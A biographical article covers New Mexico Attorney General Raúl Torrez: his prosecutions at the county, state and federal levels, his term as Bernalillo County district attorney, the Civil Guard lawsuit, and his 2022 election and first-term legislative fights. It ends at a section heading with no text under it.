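# Raúl Torrez: career as prosecutor, Bernalillo County District Attorney and New Mexico Attorney General

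## Education and early career as a state and federal prosecutor

Raúl Torrez, a Democrat from Albuquerque, is the attorney general of New Mexico. He took office in January 2023 and won a second term in November 2026. Earlier, he prosecuted cases for a local district attorney, the state attorney general and the federal government.

The powers of those three offices overlap. A district attorney (DA) is elected to run criminal prosecutions under state law in one judicial district. Most ordinary crime, from burglary to murder, goes to the DA, whose assistants handle the trials. A state attorney general (AG), also elected in New Mexico, is the state's chief legal officer. The AG can prosecute some crimes, but much of the job is civil: advising state agencies, defending them in court and suing on the state's behalf. Gary King, who became New Mexico's AG in 2007, called the office "the law firm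 for the State of New Mexico" in an interview, *King touts improvements in AG's office*. The New Mexico Attorney General's Office's *Annual Report 2008* lists separate divisions under King for civil cases, consumer protection and border violence. The agency is now called the New Mexico Department of Justice (NMDOJ), a name easily confused with that of the US Department of Justice.

Federal prosecutors work for the US Department of Justice. The president appoints one US attorney for New Mexico, and assistant US attorneys try the cases. They can charge only federal crimes, but in New Mexico these include many violent crimes because federal law applies to serious crimes on tribal land. The headlines in the department's *News and Press Releases* (2011) cover illegal re-entry, methamphetamine trafficking, bank robbery, child pornography and the sexual abuse of children in Native communities. Some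 acts, such as armed robbery, can break both state and federal law, and prosecutors then have to settle who takes the case.

### Harvard, London and Stanford

Torrez earned a bachelor's degree in government from Harvard in 1999, a master's in international political economy from the London School of Economics in 2001 and a law degree from Stanford in 2005, according to Ballotpedia's *Raul Torrez*. Between Harvard and London he worked briefly for an internet startup. The White House's *President Obama Appoints 2009-2010 Class of White House Fellows* (2009) places that job in New York and Silicon Valley, and his official biography, the State of New Mexico's *Raúl Torrez*, describes the company as "dedicated to good government". In the early 2000s he was also a development officer, usually a fundraising post, for the César E. Chávez Foundation in Los Angeles.

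Torrez chose Stanford Law School in large part for financial reasons. In *Raúl Torrez*, a profile the school produced for its alumni, he credited its loan repayment program with making a career in public service affordable. He also singled out the mock trial program, an evidence class and an adviser, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later became a justice of the California Supreme Court. Torrez said Cuéllar showed him how a career could move back and forth between policy, politics and law.

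Torrez had long wanted to try cases. His father, Presiliano Torrez, was a career federal prosecutor who handled cases against violent defendants, including cartel members, and did not want his son to watch them in court.

### The first case, in Valencia County

Torrez's first job after Stanford, in 2005, was as an assistant district attorney in Valencia County, just south of Albuquerque, where his father had started out as a lawyer. It paid $37,000 a year. A few of the paralegals and secretaries in the office had babysat him.

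The victim in the first case Torrez prosecuted was a baby named Marcelino, who had severe brain damage from being shaken. When Torrez became attorney general, he still kept the child's photograph in his office among pictures of his own family. He told Stanford Law School that his legal education had taught him some of the mechanics of practice, but that nobody can understand what it takes to speak for a victim "until you are face to face" with one.

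He also volunteered for what New Mexico prosecutors call safe house interviews, driving up to Albuquerque to listen as young children described sexual assault, beatings or neglect. "That really took a toll on me," he said. He gave this account nearly two decades later, as a politician who had made child welfare a priority, so it is probably somewhat neater than what happened. The work was ordinary for a junior prosecutor in a small office, and he was listening to abused children within months of leaving Stanford.

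### The attorney general's office, 2006 to 2009

In 2006 Torrez moved to the state attorney general's office, then under Patricia Madrid, and he stayed on when King succeeded her in January 2007. Madrid later endorsed Torrez's own run for attorney general. His announcement, *Former NM AG Patricia Madrid Endorses Raúl Torrez* (2021), quotes her as saying that he had worked for her and that she had seen his "excellent legal abilities".

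In June 2009 the White House described Torrez as an assistant attorney general in the Special Prosecutions Division, where he handled complex felonies: violent crime, white-collar crime, voter fraud and Internet Crimes Against Children cases. The last are prosecutions of people who use the internet to exploit children sexually or to trade images of abuse.

Those cases are the earliest sign of Torrez's work on the subject that later led him to sue technology companies. Unlike the later lawsuits, they were brought against individuals who were accused of particular crimes and faced prison. The emphasis does not appear to have been Torrez's own idea. King counted the fight against internet crimes against children among the improvements of his first term, so a prosecutor in that division would have handled such cases whatever his interests. The White House did not say how many cases Torrez handled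 or name any defendant, so little more can be said than that he had prosecuted crimes of this sort before 2009.

In his other assignment, Torrez worked as a federal prosecutor while still on the state's payroll. He was a Special Assistant United States Attorney, a lawyer from another office whom the US Justice Department authorizes to bring federal cases, under an arrangement usually called cross-designation. According to the White House, he was the only cross-designated prosecutor in the firearms section of the US attorney's office in Albuquerque, where he prosecuted "armed career criminals" and people with felony convictions who had guns, which federal law forbids. Armed career criminals are a category in federal law for people caught with a gun after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug crimes, and they face at least fifteen years in prison.

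States lend their lawyers this way because federal sentences are often heavier and carry no parole. State cases still move to federal prosecutors today. *Hagerman Man Sentenced in Federal Firearms and Drug Trafficking Case*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Mexico, reports a 100-month sentence in a case that federal prosecutors took over from the district attorney for the Roswell area.

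BallotReady's voter guide profile, *Raúl Torrez*, dates the cross-designation from 2008. That year he also served as chief counsel to Ben Luján, the speaker of the New Mexico House of Representatives and father of US Senator Ben Ray Luján. It was his first job in politics rather than the courts. The post may have taken up only a small part of the year, since the legislature's regular session lasts 30 days in even-numbered years.

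### A year at the US Justice Department

In 2009 Torrez, then 32, was one of 15 White House Fellows chosen from 30 national finalists. President Lyndon Johnson created the program in 1964 to give promising people early in their careers a year of close experience of the federal government. Each fellow works for a senior official, attends discussions on leadership and policy, and does community service in Washington. Torrez was the only serving prosecutor in his class, which included an Air Force lieutenant colonel, a planetary scientist and a foreign correspondent for The Washington Post. According to his biography, he had also founded a nonprofit to bring a college-preparatory charter school to low-income students in Albuquerque.

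Torrez spent a year, from 2009 to 2010, as special counsel to the Deputy Attorney General, the second-ranking official in the US Department of Justice. According to his official State of New Mexico biography, he worked on violence on the southwest border, drug cartels, and violent crime and domestic abuse in Indian Country, the legal term for reservations and certain other tribal lands. All three problems affected New Mexico at the time, as the state borders Mexico and has many tribal communities.

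The biography leaves unclear how much he shaped policy. It says he represented the department on these subjects, which could mean anything from attending meetings to negotiating for it, and it connects him with no particular decision. Both the biography and a profile by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) call him a former "senior advisor" in President Obama's Justice Department. That title is generous for a one-year fellow, although the official he advised was senior.

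### Assistant US attorney in Albuquerque

After Washington, he returned to the US attorney's office in Albuquerque, this time as a federal employee. BallotReady lists him as a special assistant from 2008 to 2010 and as an assistant US attorney from 2011 to 2013. The first range overlaps with the fellowship, so it probably does not describe continuous work in court. The second fits the case records, which place him at trial in August 2011 and prosecuting a robbery that ended in a guilty plea in October 2012. According to his official biography, he spent "nearly a decade" as an assistant prosecutor at the local, state and federal levels. The dates add up to six or seven years of that work, or about eight counting everything from 2005 to 2013.

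Torrez's largest case of this period was the trial of Jeremiah Jackson, which he prosecuted alongside his father. On the morning of April 6, 2010, Jackson handed two tellers at an Albuquerque bank a note demanding money and left with about $2,400 in a borrowed van. The bank manager noted the license plate. A police officer found the van outside a convenience store, but Jackson drove off, and she followed him onto Interstate 40 and Coors Boulevard until she lost sight of him. He took a corner too fast and hit a concrete median, sending the van into the air. It landed on a car and killed the two women inside, Kimberly Aragon-Nunez and Janice Flores, who had five children between them. Jackson fled on foot and later confessed.

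The trial lasted four days and the jury convicted in less than two hours, according to *Federal Jury Finds Jeremiah Jackson Guilty of Bank Robbery* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico, 2011), which lists both Torrezes as the prosecutors.

Jackson had confessed and there were several eyewitnesses, so the facts were hardly in doubt. The legal question was harder because nobody argued that he had meant to kill anyone. The federal bank robbery statute has a separate provision for a robber who kills a person while trying to avoid arrest. It works like the felony-murder rule in many states, under which someone who commits a dangerous felony is criminally responsible for a resulting death even without proof of intent to kill. Jackson's lawyers argued that the jury should have been required to find some guilty state of mind about the deaths themselves. Otherwise, they said, the law would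 punish a pure accident with life in prison.

The Tenth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, upheld the conviction in November 2013, though Circuit Judge Kelly described the women as "accidentally killed." According to Midpage's *United States v. Jackson* (2013), a legal database's digest of the ruling, the robber's knowing decision to rob the bank was the only guilty mind the statute required. Jackson had not testified, and the defense argued that the prosecution's closing remarks about "accepting responsibility" invited jurors to hold his silence against him. The court rejected that argument because it took the remarks to be about his guilt and thought the trial judge's instruction had cured any harm.

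The government lost on one point. The trial judge had imposed two concurrent life terms, one for each death. The statute punishes the killing of "any person", and the court found it unclear whether two deaths in one crash make one offense or two. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve that kind of doubt in the defendant's favor, so one of the sentences had to be vacated. This changed little for Jackson because the other life term remained.

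A smaller case that Torrez prosecuted shows how local and federal prosecutors divide their work. On September 12, 2011, Abraham Sedillo and another man robbed a Blake's Lotaburger restaurant in Moriarty, east of Albuquerque, shortly before closing. Sedillo had a revolver and his partner had a knife. The employees recognized Sedillo because he had worked there the year before, and police arrested him the next day on a state warrant. He was held in local custody on state charges for seven months. In March 2012, a federal grand jury indicted him under the Hobbs Act, which makes it a federal crime to rob a business engaged in interstate commerce, and he was moved to federal custody in April. He pleaded guilty without a deal in October 2012 and was later sentenced to 51 months in prison. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico's *Albuquerque Man Sentenced to Federal Prison for Armed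 Robbery* names Torrez and William Pflugrath as the prosecutors. The local district attorney's office had helped with the investigation.

### Which Torrez?

An inconsistency in Torrez's name complicates the search for more of his federal cases. *White House Announces National Finalists for the 2009-2010 Class* (2009) lists "Presiliano Torrez", an assistant attorney general from Albuquerque, but no Raúl Torrez. Presiliano is his father's name, but the entry must refer to Raúl. The job and city match his, and the other 14 people who became fellows with him that June all appear among the May finalists. Either he shares his father's first name on official papers or someone in the press office made a mistake.

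Even so, federal cases under the name Presiliano are unlikely to be Raúl's, since the Jackson announcement lists the two men side by side and calls the younger one Raul, as does the announcement of Sedillo's sentence. The distinction particularly affects the record on crimes against children, where two cases almost certainly belong to the father. In 2012 a man from Tijeras received fifteen years for producing child pornography in the 1990s, and the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico's *Joseph Martinez Sentenced to Fifteen Years in Prison* (2012) names "Presliano Torrez" as one of the two prosecutors. The Department of Justice also credits Presiliano A. Torrez with a child sexual abuse case from the Jicarilla Apache Reservation that ended in a guilty plea in May 2013.

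According to his official biography, Raúl Torrez prosecuted child pornographers, sexual predators, bank robbers and armed career criminals "in both state and federal court". The Jackson verdict confirms that he prosecuted a bank robber, and the 2009 White House biography supports the claims about gun cases and, at the state level, internet crimes against children. These sources do not show a federal child exploitation case under his own name, and the two cases that most resemble one were probably his father's.

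### Private practice

Torrez left the US attorney's office in 2013 and opened a firm, Torrez Law & Strategy, where he was managing partner and, by most accounts, the only lawyer. These are the least documented years of his career. His official biography omits them, and Stanford Law School's profile describes him as having worked as a prosecutor ever since graduation, apart from the year in Washington. Ballotpedia took its mention of the firm from his LinkedIn page. He ran the firm until January 2017, when he became district attorney of Bernalillo County after winning the 2016 election without a Republican opponent.

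## Bernalillo County District Attorney, 2017 to 2022

Kari Brandenburg, who had been district attorney for four terms, did not run again in 2016. Torrez ran in the Democratic primary against Edmund Perea, a retired Albuquerque police sergeant with a private law practice. Torrez promised to put his most experienced prosecutors on violent crime and to steer lower-level offenders into treatment.

George Soros, the billionaire donor, was then backing prosecutor candidates with similar ideas around the country. On May 26, less than two weeks before the primary, he gave $107,000 to a new committee supporting Torrez, according to NM Political Report's *Soros funded super PAC supports Torrez for BernCo DA* (2016). The committee spent about $92,500 on media, mostly radio spots using recordings of Torrez's speeches, and $11,500 on polling. Torrez's spokesman, Alan Packman, said the campaign did not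 coordinate with the committee "in any way whatsoever" but appreciated support from groups that shared Torrez's vision. Perea asked why someone with no connection to the county wanted to help choose its prosecutor.

The donation probably did not decide the race. Torrez had raised more than $352,000 himself, almost four times as much as Perea, and he won by 66.9% to 33.1%, according to UNC's *New Mexico*, a database of prosecutors' elections. Simon Kubiak, the Republican nominee, withdrew later that month. He had about $1,600 in the bank and called his reasons "purely financial," according to NM Political Report's *Kubiak drops out of BernCo DA race* (2016). Torrez took office on January 1, 2017, and ran unopposed in both the primary and the general election in 2020, so the 2016 primary was his only contested election for district attorney.

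### The felony backlog and the Case Management Order

Torrez inherited thousands of felony cases in which prosecutors had not yet filed charges in district court. His office put the number at nearly 8,000 in June 2017. He blamed much of the backlog on the Case Management Order, a set of deadlines that the New Mexico Supreme Court had imposed on criminal cases in Bernalillo County in February 2015.

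The Supreme Court was trying to clear an earlier court backlog. Before the reforms, the county jail held over 1,000 more people than expected, and inmates there waited an average of 222 days for their cases to end, compared with 162 days in other New Mexico counties. Judges postponed cases at about twice the national rate. These figures come from a state commission's findings, which the Second Judicial District Court (2017) reproduced in its defense of the order.

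Under the original deadlines, the court had to arraign a defendant, meaning announce the charges and take a plea, within seven days of indictment if the person was in custody and within ten days otherwise. The deadline for prosecutors to hand over their evidence ran from the arraignment. Judges then assigned each case to a track based on its complexity. The simplest cases had to reach trial within seven months and the most complex within 15. If either side broke the rule, the judge had to impose a sanction, such as excluding evidence or dismissing the case. Prosecutors could refile the charges after a dismissal "without prejudice", but they had to repeat much of the work.

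In its *Report on the Impact of the Case Management Order* (2017), Torrez's Second Judicial District Attorney's Office objected that the order gave defense lawyers good reason to turn down early plea offers, demand extensive evidence and wait for prosecutors to miss a deadline. After judges had dismissed or severely weakened hundreds of cases, Brandenburg's office stopped filing new felony charges until it had everything the order might require. Uncharged cases piled up, and the suspects often stayed free. Torrez said he would end that policy whether or not the court changed the deadlines.

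Some of the examples were embarrassing for the judges. One defendant with four pending cases asked the court to dismiss all four because of a late arraignment. Judges dismissed three and let the fourth go to trial, although the same objection applied to each. In another case, the court failed three times to have a defendant brought from the local jail and then dismissed the charges.

The link to rising crime was harder to prove. Between 2014 and 2016, pending violent and property cases each fell by 40%, while vehicle thefts in the Albuquerque area rose by 117%, robberies by 42% and murders by 103%. Those trends fit Torrez's explanation, but they also fit others, including the city's shrinking police force over the same years. The uncharged cases also resulted directly from a choice prosecutors made, even if under pressure.

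In September 2017 the judges replied with a count showing that the DA's office had initiated 1,810 of the 2,787 dismissals in 2016. The problems that Torrez's report highlighted, such as late arraignments, absent defendants, undisclosed evidence and missed witness interviews, accounted for 315 dismissals, or about 11%. Judges had ordered 223 of those 315. The judges attributed most of the trouble to how prosecutors used their staff and to delays in getting evidence from the Albuquerque police. They also reported that only about 10% of defendants placed under pretrial supervision at their first felony appearance were indicted or sent on for trial within the 60-day limit, which meant that many cases collapsed before the order applied to them.

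Both sides were partly right. Technical dismissals were much rarer than Torrez's language suggested. But his main complaint was about charges that prosecutors held back for fear of missing the deadlines, and a count of dismissals doesn't include those.

The Supreme Court compromised in December 2017. The New Mexico Administrative Office of the Courts' *Supreme Court Revises Case Management Order in Bernalillo County* (2017) lists changes including a few more days for some early steps and trial extensions of up to 60 days in the most complex cases. Judges could no longer punish prosecutors for a defendant's absence that was not the prosecutors' fault, and prosecutors could refile dismissed charges without proving probable cause again. The limits of seven to 15 months remained. Torrez asked the court to reconsider the order again as COVID restrictions lifted, according to KOB's *In letter to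 New Mexico Supreme Court, DA Torrez pushes procedural changes*.

Other prosecutors objected to the deadlines before and after Torrez. Brandenburg and the city's police chief had asked for changes before he did, according to NM Political Report. The Supreme Court later extended similar deadlines to Doña Ana County and Santa Fe. In 2025 the district attorney in Las Cruces, Fernando Macias, told legislators that judges there had dismissed more than 700 cases over missed deadlines in about two years, as reported in KANW's *Las Cruces DA wants strict case deadlines lifted* (2025). Macias had himself been a district judge for 11 years.

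### Pretrial detention and grand jury time

Torrez's other long dispute with the judges was over which defendants should wait for trial in jail. In November 2016, New Mexico voters amended the state constitution so that courts could no longer keep people in jail only because they were too poor to post a bond. In exchange, judges gained the power to order pretrial detention, which means holding a felony defendant without bail, if prosecutors proved by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would protect the public.

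Torrez's office used the new power heavily. In their 2017 reply, the judges complained that many of the office's motions concerned people who were already in jail on other cases, or whose existing release conditions a judge could simply tighten. Prosecutors withdrew some motions, and in other cases they later dropped the charges or accepted a misdemeanor plea. Torrez thought judges were demanding too much proof at this early stage. He won an important point in *State ex rel. Torrez v. Whitaker* (2018), when the state Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not always have to bring live witnesses to a detention hearing.

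He also wanted to shift the burden of proof from prosecutors to some defendants. Under a "rebuttable presumption", a judge would assume that people accused of certain serious crimes were dangerous unless they produced evidence that they could be released safely. Torrez and Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham, also a Democrat, supported such a bill in the 2022 legislative session. Public defenders argued that it would jail people who were still legally innocent and that the 2016 amendment had deliberately put the burden on prosecutors. The legislature passed a crime package that year without the presumption.

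Research on released defendants gave the opponents their best evidence. In *How Accurate Are Rebuttable Presumptions of Pretrial Dangerousness?* (2023), Cristopher Moore, Elise Ferguson and Paul Guerin applied various proposed presumptions to the records of more than 15,000 felony defendants whom New Mexico judges had released over four years. Of the people each presumption would have detained, at most 8% were charged with a new violent crime before trial, and at most 5% with a new violent felony. Between 71% and 90% were not charged with any new crime. They estimated that the broadest proposals would have jailed 20 or more people to prevent one violent felony.

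Those figures exclude crimes that police never solved, so the true rate of reoffending was higher, but the undercount would have to be very large for most of these defendants to have been dangerous. Supporters of the bill could still argue that a single murder by someone on release outweighs many unnecessary weeks in jail. That is a value judgment, but the data suggest that the proposed rules were a poor way to identify the few dangerous defendants.

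The dispute over grand juries concerned an earlier stage of a felony case. New Mexico prosecutors can get a felony case to trial in two main ways. They can present evidence privately to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to indict, or they can call witnesses at a preliminary hearing, where the defense can cross-examine them and a judge decides whether the case goes forward. A preliminary hearing tests the case sooner but takes more of prosecutors' and police officers' time.

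When the district court planned to cut grand jury time in favor of preliminary hearings, Torrez and Albuquerque's mayor, Tim Keller, asked the state Supreme Court to stop it. The judges responded that 65% of the cases Torrez's office had charged through grand juries ended in dismissal, acquittal or mistrial, according to Dinelli (2019), a local blogger who later opposed Torrez's bid for attorney general. The Supreme Court declined to intervene and told Torrez to work through the county's criminal justice council. The 65% figure does not mean that all of those cases were weak, because prosecutors can refile a dismissed case and a sound case can fail when a witness is reluctant. But it did support the judges' view that weak cases were getting through too easily.

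### Data, cold cases and the crime figures

Torrez set up a Crime Strategies Unit, following a model that the Manhattan district attorney had introduced in 2010. Analysts in such units look across cases for the people and places behind a disproportionate share of crime, whereas prosecutors usually handle cases one at a time as police send them in. The analysts' work lets a prosecutor facing what looks like a minor theft see the suspect's wider record. Torrez told Stanford Law School that his office had built one of the first platforms to combine data from separate systems for this purpose, but he did not give a measure of its effect on crime.

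Torrez also said that his office was the first in New Mexico to use forensic genealogy on cold cases, including sexual assaults. Investigators upload DNA from a crime scene to a genealogy database and look for the offender's distant relatives. They then build family trees until they find someone whose age and location fit the crime, and compare that person's DNA with the sample. The method can produce a suspect when police databases hold no match. Torrez's campaign also credited him with tackling a backlog of untested rape kits and making information about police misconduct public.

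Property crime in Albuquerque declined while Torrez was DA, and car theft fell sharply from its 2017 peak, though in 2019 the police department had to correct figures that had exaggerated the improvement. Homicides rose from about 70 in 2017 to well over 100 in both 2021 and 2022, each a record for the city at the time.

This mixed record also fits poorly with his theory about the Case Management Order. Car theft, which he had linked to the order's main deadlines, fell even though those deadlines stayed in place throughout. Murder rose in many American cities after 2020, including cities with no such order, and a district attorney has limited influence over either trend. By 2022, Torrez's campaign was describing crime as a crisis he had been "sworn in during" rather than one he had ended.

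### The killing of Victoria Martens

The most notorious case Torrez inherited was the murder of Victoria Martens, a ten-year-old whose dismembered body police found in her family's Albuquerque apartment in August 2016. They arrested her mother, Michelle Martens; her mother's boyfriend, Fabian Gonzales; and his cousin, Jessica Kelley. Michelle Martens told detectives she had watched the other two drug, rape and kill her daughter.

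In June 2018 Torrez announced that much of this account was false. Investigators had concluded that Martens and Gonzales were away from the apartment when Victoria died, and had found DNA from an unidentified man on her body. Prosecutors dropped the murder and rape charges against Gonzales. Martens pleaded guilty to child abuse resulting in death, which carried 12 to 15 years in prison.

Kelley pleaded no contest in 2019 to child abuse resulting in death and other charges, and a judge sentenced her to 44 years in 2022. That July a jury convicted Gonzales of reckless child abuse resulting in death and tampering with evidence. Prosecutors argued that he created the danger that led to the killing and then helped hide it. He received 37 and a half years. When Torrez left the DA's office, nobody had publicly identified the man whose DNA was on the body.

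Torrez had to correct the story because a prosecutor may not ask a jury to believe a confession he knows is untrue. The downside was that all three defendants went to prison for their part in a child's death while, under the state's own theory, the killer was someone it could not identify.

### The suit against the New Mexico Civil Guard

On June 15, 2020, protesters near Albuquerque's Old Town demanded the removal of a statue of the Spanish conquistador Juan de Oñate. Members of the New Mexico Civil Guard, a self-declared militia, arrived in matching camouflage with assault rifles and said they were there to protect the statue. A man who apparently did not belong to the group hit several women and then shot and wounded a protester, according to the State of New Mexico's *Verified Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2020).

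Torrez filed that complaint on July 13, less than a month later. The suit was civil, so he sought a court order rather than prison sentences. One state law allows district attorneys to bring civil cases in which the state has an interest. Another allows any public officer to sue over a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms the community at large. Torrez argued that the Civil Guard was a nuisance because it acted as a private police force and army. New Mexico makes it a crime to exercise a peace officer's functions without authority, and its constitution allows only the governor to call out a militia.

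The approach let Torrez act without waiting for a militia member to shoot someone and without challenging the right to own guns. The complaint relied on *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the 2008 US Supreme Court decision that recognized an individual right to carry weapons but left states free to ban private paramilitary groups.

Torrez told KUNM that his suit against the New Mexico Civil Guard was the first civil suit in the country to stop extremist groups from acting in public spaces (*Bernalillo County DA seeks default judgment after NM Civil Guard destroys evidence*, 2022). He was wrong, since his own complaint cited an earlier suit by the city of Charlottesville, Virginia, against militias after the white supremacist rally there in 2017. The Institute for Constitutional Advocacy and Protection (ICAP) at Georgetown University's law school, his partner in the New Mexico suit, had represented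 Charlottesville. ICAP's *ICAP Teams with Bernalillo County District Attorney Raúl Torrez in Civil Suit* (2020) made the narrower claim that the New Mexico suit was the first of its kind by a district attorney.

The Civil Guard had used Facebook to recruit members, tell them what to wear and summon them to protests. Prosecutors had saved many of the posts but needed to prove who had posted them, so they asked Facebook for subscriber records, which include names, contact details, internet addresses and login histories but not messages or photographs. Facebook had removed the accounts around August 19, 2020, under its policy on dangerous organizations.

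*Meet and Confer Declaration of James Grayson* (Grayson, 2021), a sworn chronology by Torrez's chief deputy, gives the sequence of events. On the night of the shooting, the office asked Facebook to preserve the group's account. Facebook confirmed the request but warned that the preserved data would expire after 90 days unless the office requested an extension. The declaration mentions no extension, and federal law allows only one, for another 90 days, which would have ended in December. The office did not serve its first subpoena, covering nine accounts, until January 19, 2021.

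Facebook first objected that a New Mexico subpoena had no force in California until a court there adopted it, and that the Stored Communications Act, the federal law protecting customers' data, did not allow disclosure in response to this kind of civil subpoena. On May 17, its lawyers said that the records for all but one account no longer existed. Prosecutors served a California version of the subpoena in August. Facebook searched again, repeated that it had deleted the records and said it could not recover them. It offered a formal declaration that it had no such records, but did not offer the sworn statement Torrez's office wanted from Facebook's chief technology officer about whether they could be recovered.

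On November 15, 2021, Torrez asked a court in San Mateo County, California, to enforce the subpoena. In *Petition and Memorandum to Enforce Subpoena*, Wang, Torrez and colleagues (2021) argued that a trillion-dollar company that profits from user data could presumably retrieve it, but they had no direct evidence that the records survived. Torrez made a better argument in public, asking how Facebook would recognize the same people when they opened new accounts if it had really destroyed the records (*District Attorney Raúl Torrez Files Petition Against Facebook*, Georgetown Law's ICAP, 2021). However, his own office had waited seven months to send a subpoena after being told that the preserved data would expire. By the time of the petition, Facebook had renamed itself Meta, and Torrez would sue it again as attorney general.

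He won without the records. In September 2021 the New Mexico court had allowed all his legal claims to proceed. At a deposition the following March, the Civil Guard's founder, Bryce Provance, refused to answer most questions and testified that he had shredded and burned membership records, poured bleach on his computer's hard drive and set it on fire. The group's lawyer withdrew, and it did not hire another. On October 7, 2022, Judge Elaine Lujan entered a default judgment, which a court can grant when one side fails to defend itself properly. Her order bars the group, its members and any successor from operating in public as a military unit without the governor's authorization, and from using organized force to police protests (Georgetown Law's ICAP, *New Mexico Court Enjoins New Mexico Civil Guard*, 2022).

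The New Mexico Civil Guard defaulted, so no trial tested the evidence against it. The list of filings in *State v. New Mexico Civil Guard* (2020), from Georgetown Law's ICAP, ends with the injunction and includes no ruling on the Facebook petition.

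## Election as attorney general in 2022, first term and re-election

Attorney General Hector Balderas, a Democrat, could not run again in 2022 because New Mexico limits the office to two consecutive four-year terms. Torrez and State Auditor Brian Colón, also Democrats, both entered the race in May 2021. No Republican had held the office since the end of 1990, so the Democratic primary looked harder to win than the general election.

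### The 2022 primary

Party activists favored Colón. Nearly 1,000 Democrats voted at the party's convention in March 2022, and he beat Torrez by 61.5% to 38.5%, according to figures that Dinelli (2022) reproduced. But a SurveyUSA poll of voters in early May put Torrez ahead by 34% to 28%, with 38% undecided.

Torrez campaigned on his courtroom experience. His campaign website, as quoted by Ballotpedia, called him the only candidate "who has actually prosecuted criminals in a courtroom" and said the state needed "a prosecutor, not a politician". Colón attacked Torrez's record as a prosecutor. In a debate on KRQE television, he said that the attorney general should step in where district attorneys "take a walk" from cases. He also criticized Torrez for refusing to meet the families of crime victims, which had led to protests outside the DA's office. This account of the debate comes from Dinelli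 (2022), who openly supported Colón.

Albuquerque's homicides made Torrez vulnerable on crime, but his failed push for stricter pretrial detention may have helped him. In the same SurveyUSA poll, 71% of likely voters wanted it to be harder for people charged with violent felonies to be released before trial.

He won the primary on June 7 by 53.5% to 46.5%, a margin of fewer than 10,000 votes. He had promised to fight crime, build up the office's capacity for consumer lawsuits, and win a long dispute with Texas over Rio Grande water, according to AP's *Raúl Torrez wins Democratic primary for attorney general* (2022).

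### The general election against Jeremy Gay

The Republican nominee, Jeremy Gay, was a Gallup lawyer and former Marine Corps judge advocate, or military lawyer. He called crime the "single, laser-focused issue" of the race. At a July campaign stop covered by the Las Cruces Bulletin, he said weak enforcement had made Albuquerque a haven for organized crime. He promised to review every district attorney's office and police agency in the state and then write a plan against the cartels.

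Gay also thought Torrez had the wrong priorities. The US Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June, ending the constitutional right to abortion, and Gay said Torrez's first aim was to write that right into state law. "That's not what New Mexico needs most right now," he said. An attorney general cannot pass such a law, though he can lobby for it and defend it in court. Gay said he would uphold the state's existing law on reproductive rights.

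In late October, Torrez's website still described him as the only prosecutor in the race, a claim that fit less well against Gay than it had against Colón. Gay had been a special assistant US attorney, the same kind of post Torrez once held, and said he had prosecuted crimes in that job. He had also survived a lawsuit over whether he had lived in New Mexico long enough to run, according to KUNM's *Bernalillo county district attorney and military judge compete in the attorney general* (2022). A September poll paid for by Gay's campaign put him one point behind, but every independent poll that autumn gave Torrez a lead of at least ten points.

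Torrez won in November by 388,592 votes to 314,023, or 55.3% to 44.7%. He took 61% in Bernalillo County, where he was district attorney, and his margin there accounted for almost three quarters of his statewide lead. He lost Valencia County, where he had tried his first case, by nine points. His statewide share was 6.5 points below Balderas's in 2018.

### First-term priorities

Torrez took the oath on January 1, 2023, as the state's 32nd attorney general. A *Spotlight* profile on State AG Report, a website that follows attorneys general, lists three priorities for his first term: improving the criminal justice system; preventing crime and protecting the public from dangerous offenders; and protecting and strengthening access to reproductive health care. Within a few months, Torrez was calling the protection of children, which is not on that list, his top priority.

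In one of his first disputes with another state body, Torrez had to tell the State Livestock Board that it could not arrest federal agents for shooting feral cattle. The US Forest Service planned to shoot the cattle from helicopters in southern New Mexico, and members of the board had said that they would arrest the agents who did it.

### Senate Bill 426 and the pocket veto

Torrez's first big request to the legislature was for a civil rights division in his office. Senator Joseph Cervantes, a Las Cruces Democrat, introduced the proposal for him as Senate Bill 426 in February 2023. The division could have taken up discrimination of any kind, but Torrez wanted it to start with children in the care of the Children, Youth and Families Department (CYFD), the state's child welfare agency. Foster children were sleeping in the agency's offices, and one of them, a ten-year-old, had allegedly been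 sexually assaulted there.

The attorney general could already sue over civil rights violations, but he had no easy way to get evidence before suing. The New Mexico Legislature's *Senate Bill 426* (2023) would have let him issue a "civil investigative demand", which works much like a subpoena but doesn't require him to file a lawsuit first. As introduced, the bill gave the recipient at least ten days to produce documents and required compliance even where another law made the records confidential. A recipient who thought the demand went too far could ask a judge to narrow it. If the documents showed a violation, the division could sue or accept a written promise to stop, and a broken promise would count as evidence of the violation in any later suit.

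Private lawsuits already cost the state money when children came to harm, but Torrez argued in AP's *Top prosecutor seeks civil rights division to help children* (2023) that families who settle often give up the right to discuss the case or to demand changes at the agency. He wanted to negotiate agreements that a court would oversee and an independent monitor would check. Searchlight New Mexico (2023), an investigative news organization, told him that the state had a history of signing such agreements and then never fully complying. "Is it a perfect system? No," he replied. The news organization also asked how the attorney general could sue agencies that his office normally defends. Under the bill, an agency he sued would get outside lawyers.

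The Senate passed the bill 23 to 15. The House passed it 50 to 13, according to LegiScan's *NM SB426* (2023), and the Senate accepted the House's changes on March 18, the last day of the session. One Republican opponent, Senator David Gallegos, supported tighter oversight of CYFD but doubted that the office would enforce discrimination law evenhandedly.

Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham then had until April 7 to act. In New Mexico, a bill that reaches the governor at the end of a session dies if she does not sign it by the deadline. This is called a pocket veto. She does not have to give reasons, and the legislature has already adjourned.

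Before the deadline to sign the Civil Rights Division bill, the governor said that it might limit her administration's freedom to overhaul the Children, Youth and Families Department and that prosecutors already had the tools they needed. After the veto, her office said that the bill would "muddy the intent of the legislation", create barriers for child victims and confuse agencies already doing the work. She also suggested that the attorney general's office was too busy with crime to do more civil work. In KOB 4's *AG Raúl Torrez responds to pocket veto of Civil Rights Division*, Torrez said that he had listened to those remarks several times and could not make sense of them, since his budget included money for more litigators. He said he would use the authority he already had.

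The governor was right that he could bring cases without the bill. On the question of evidence, later events favored Torrez.

### The fight with the child welfare agency

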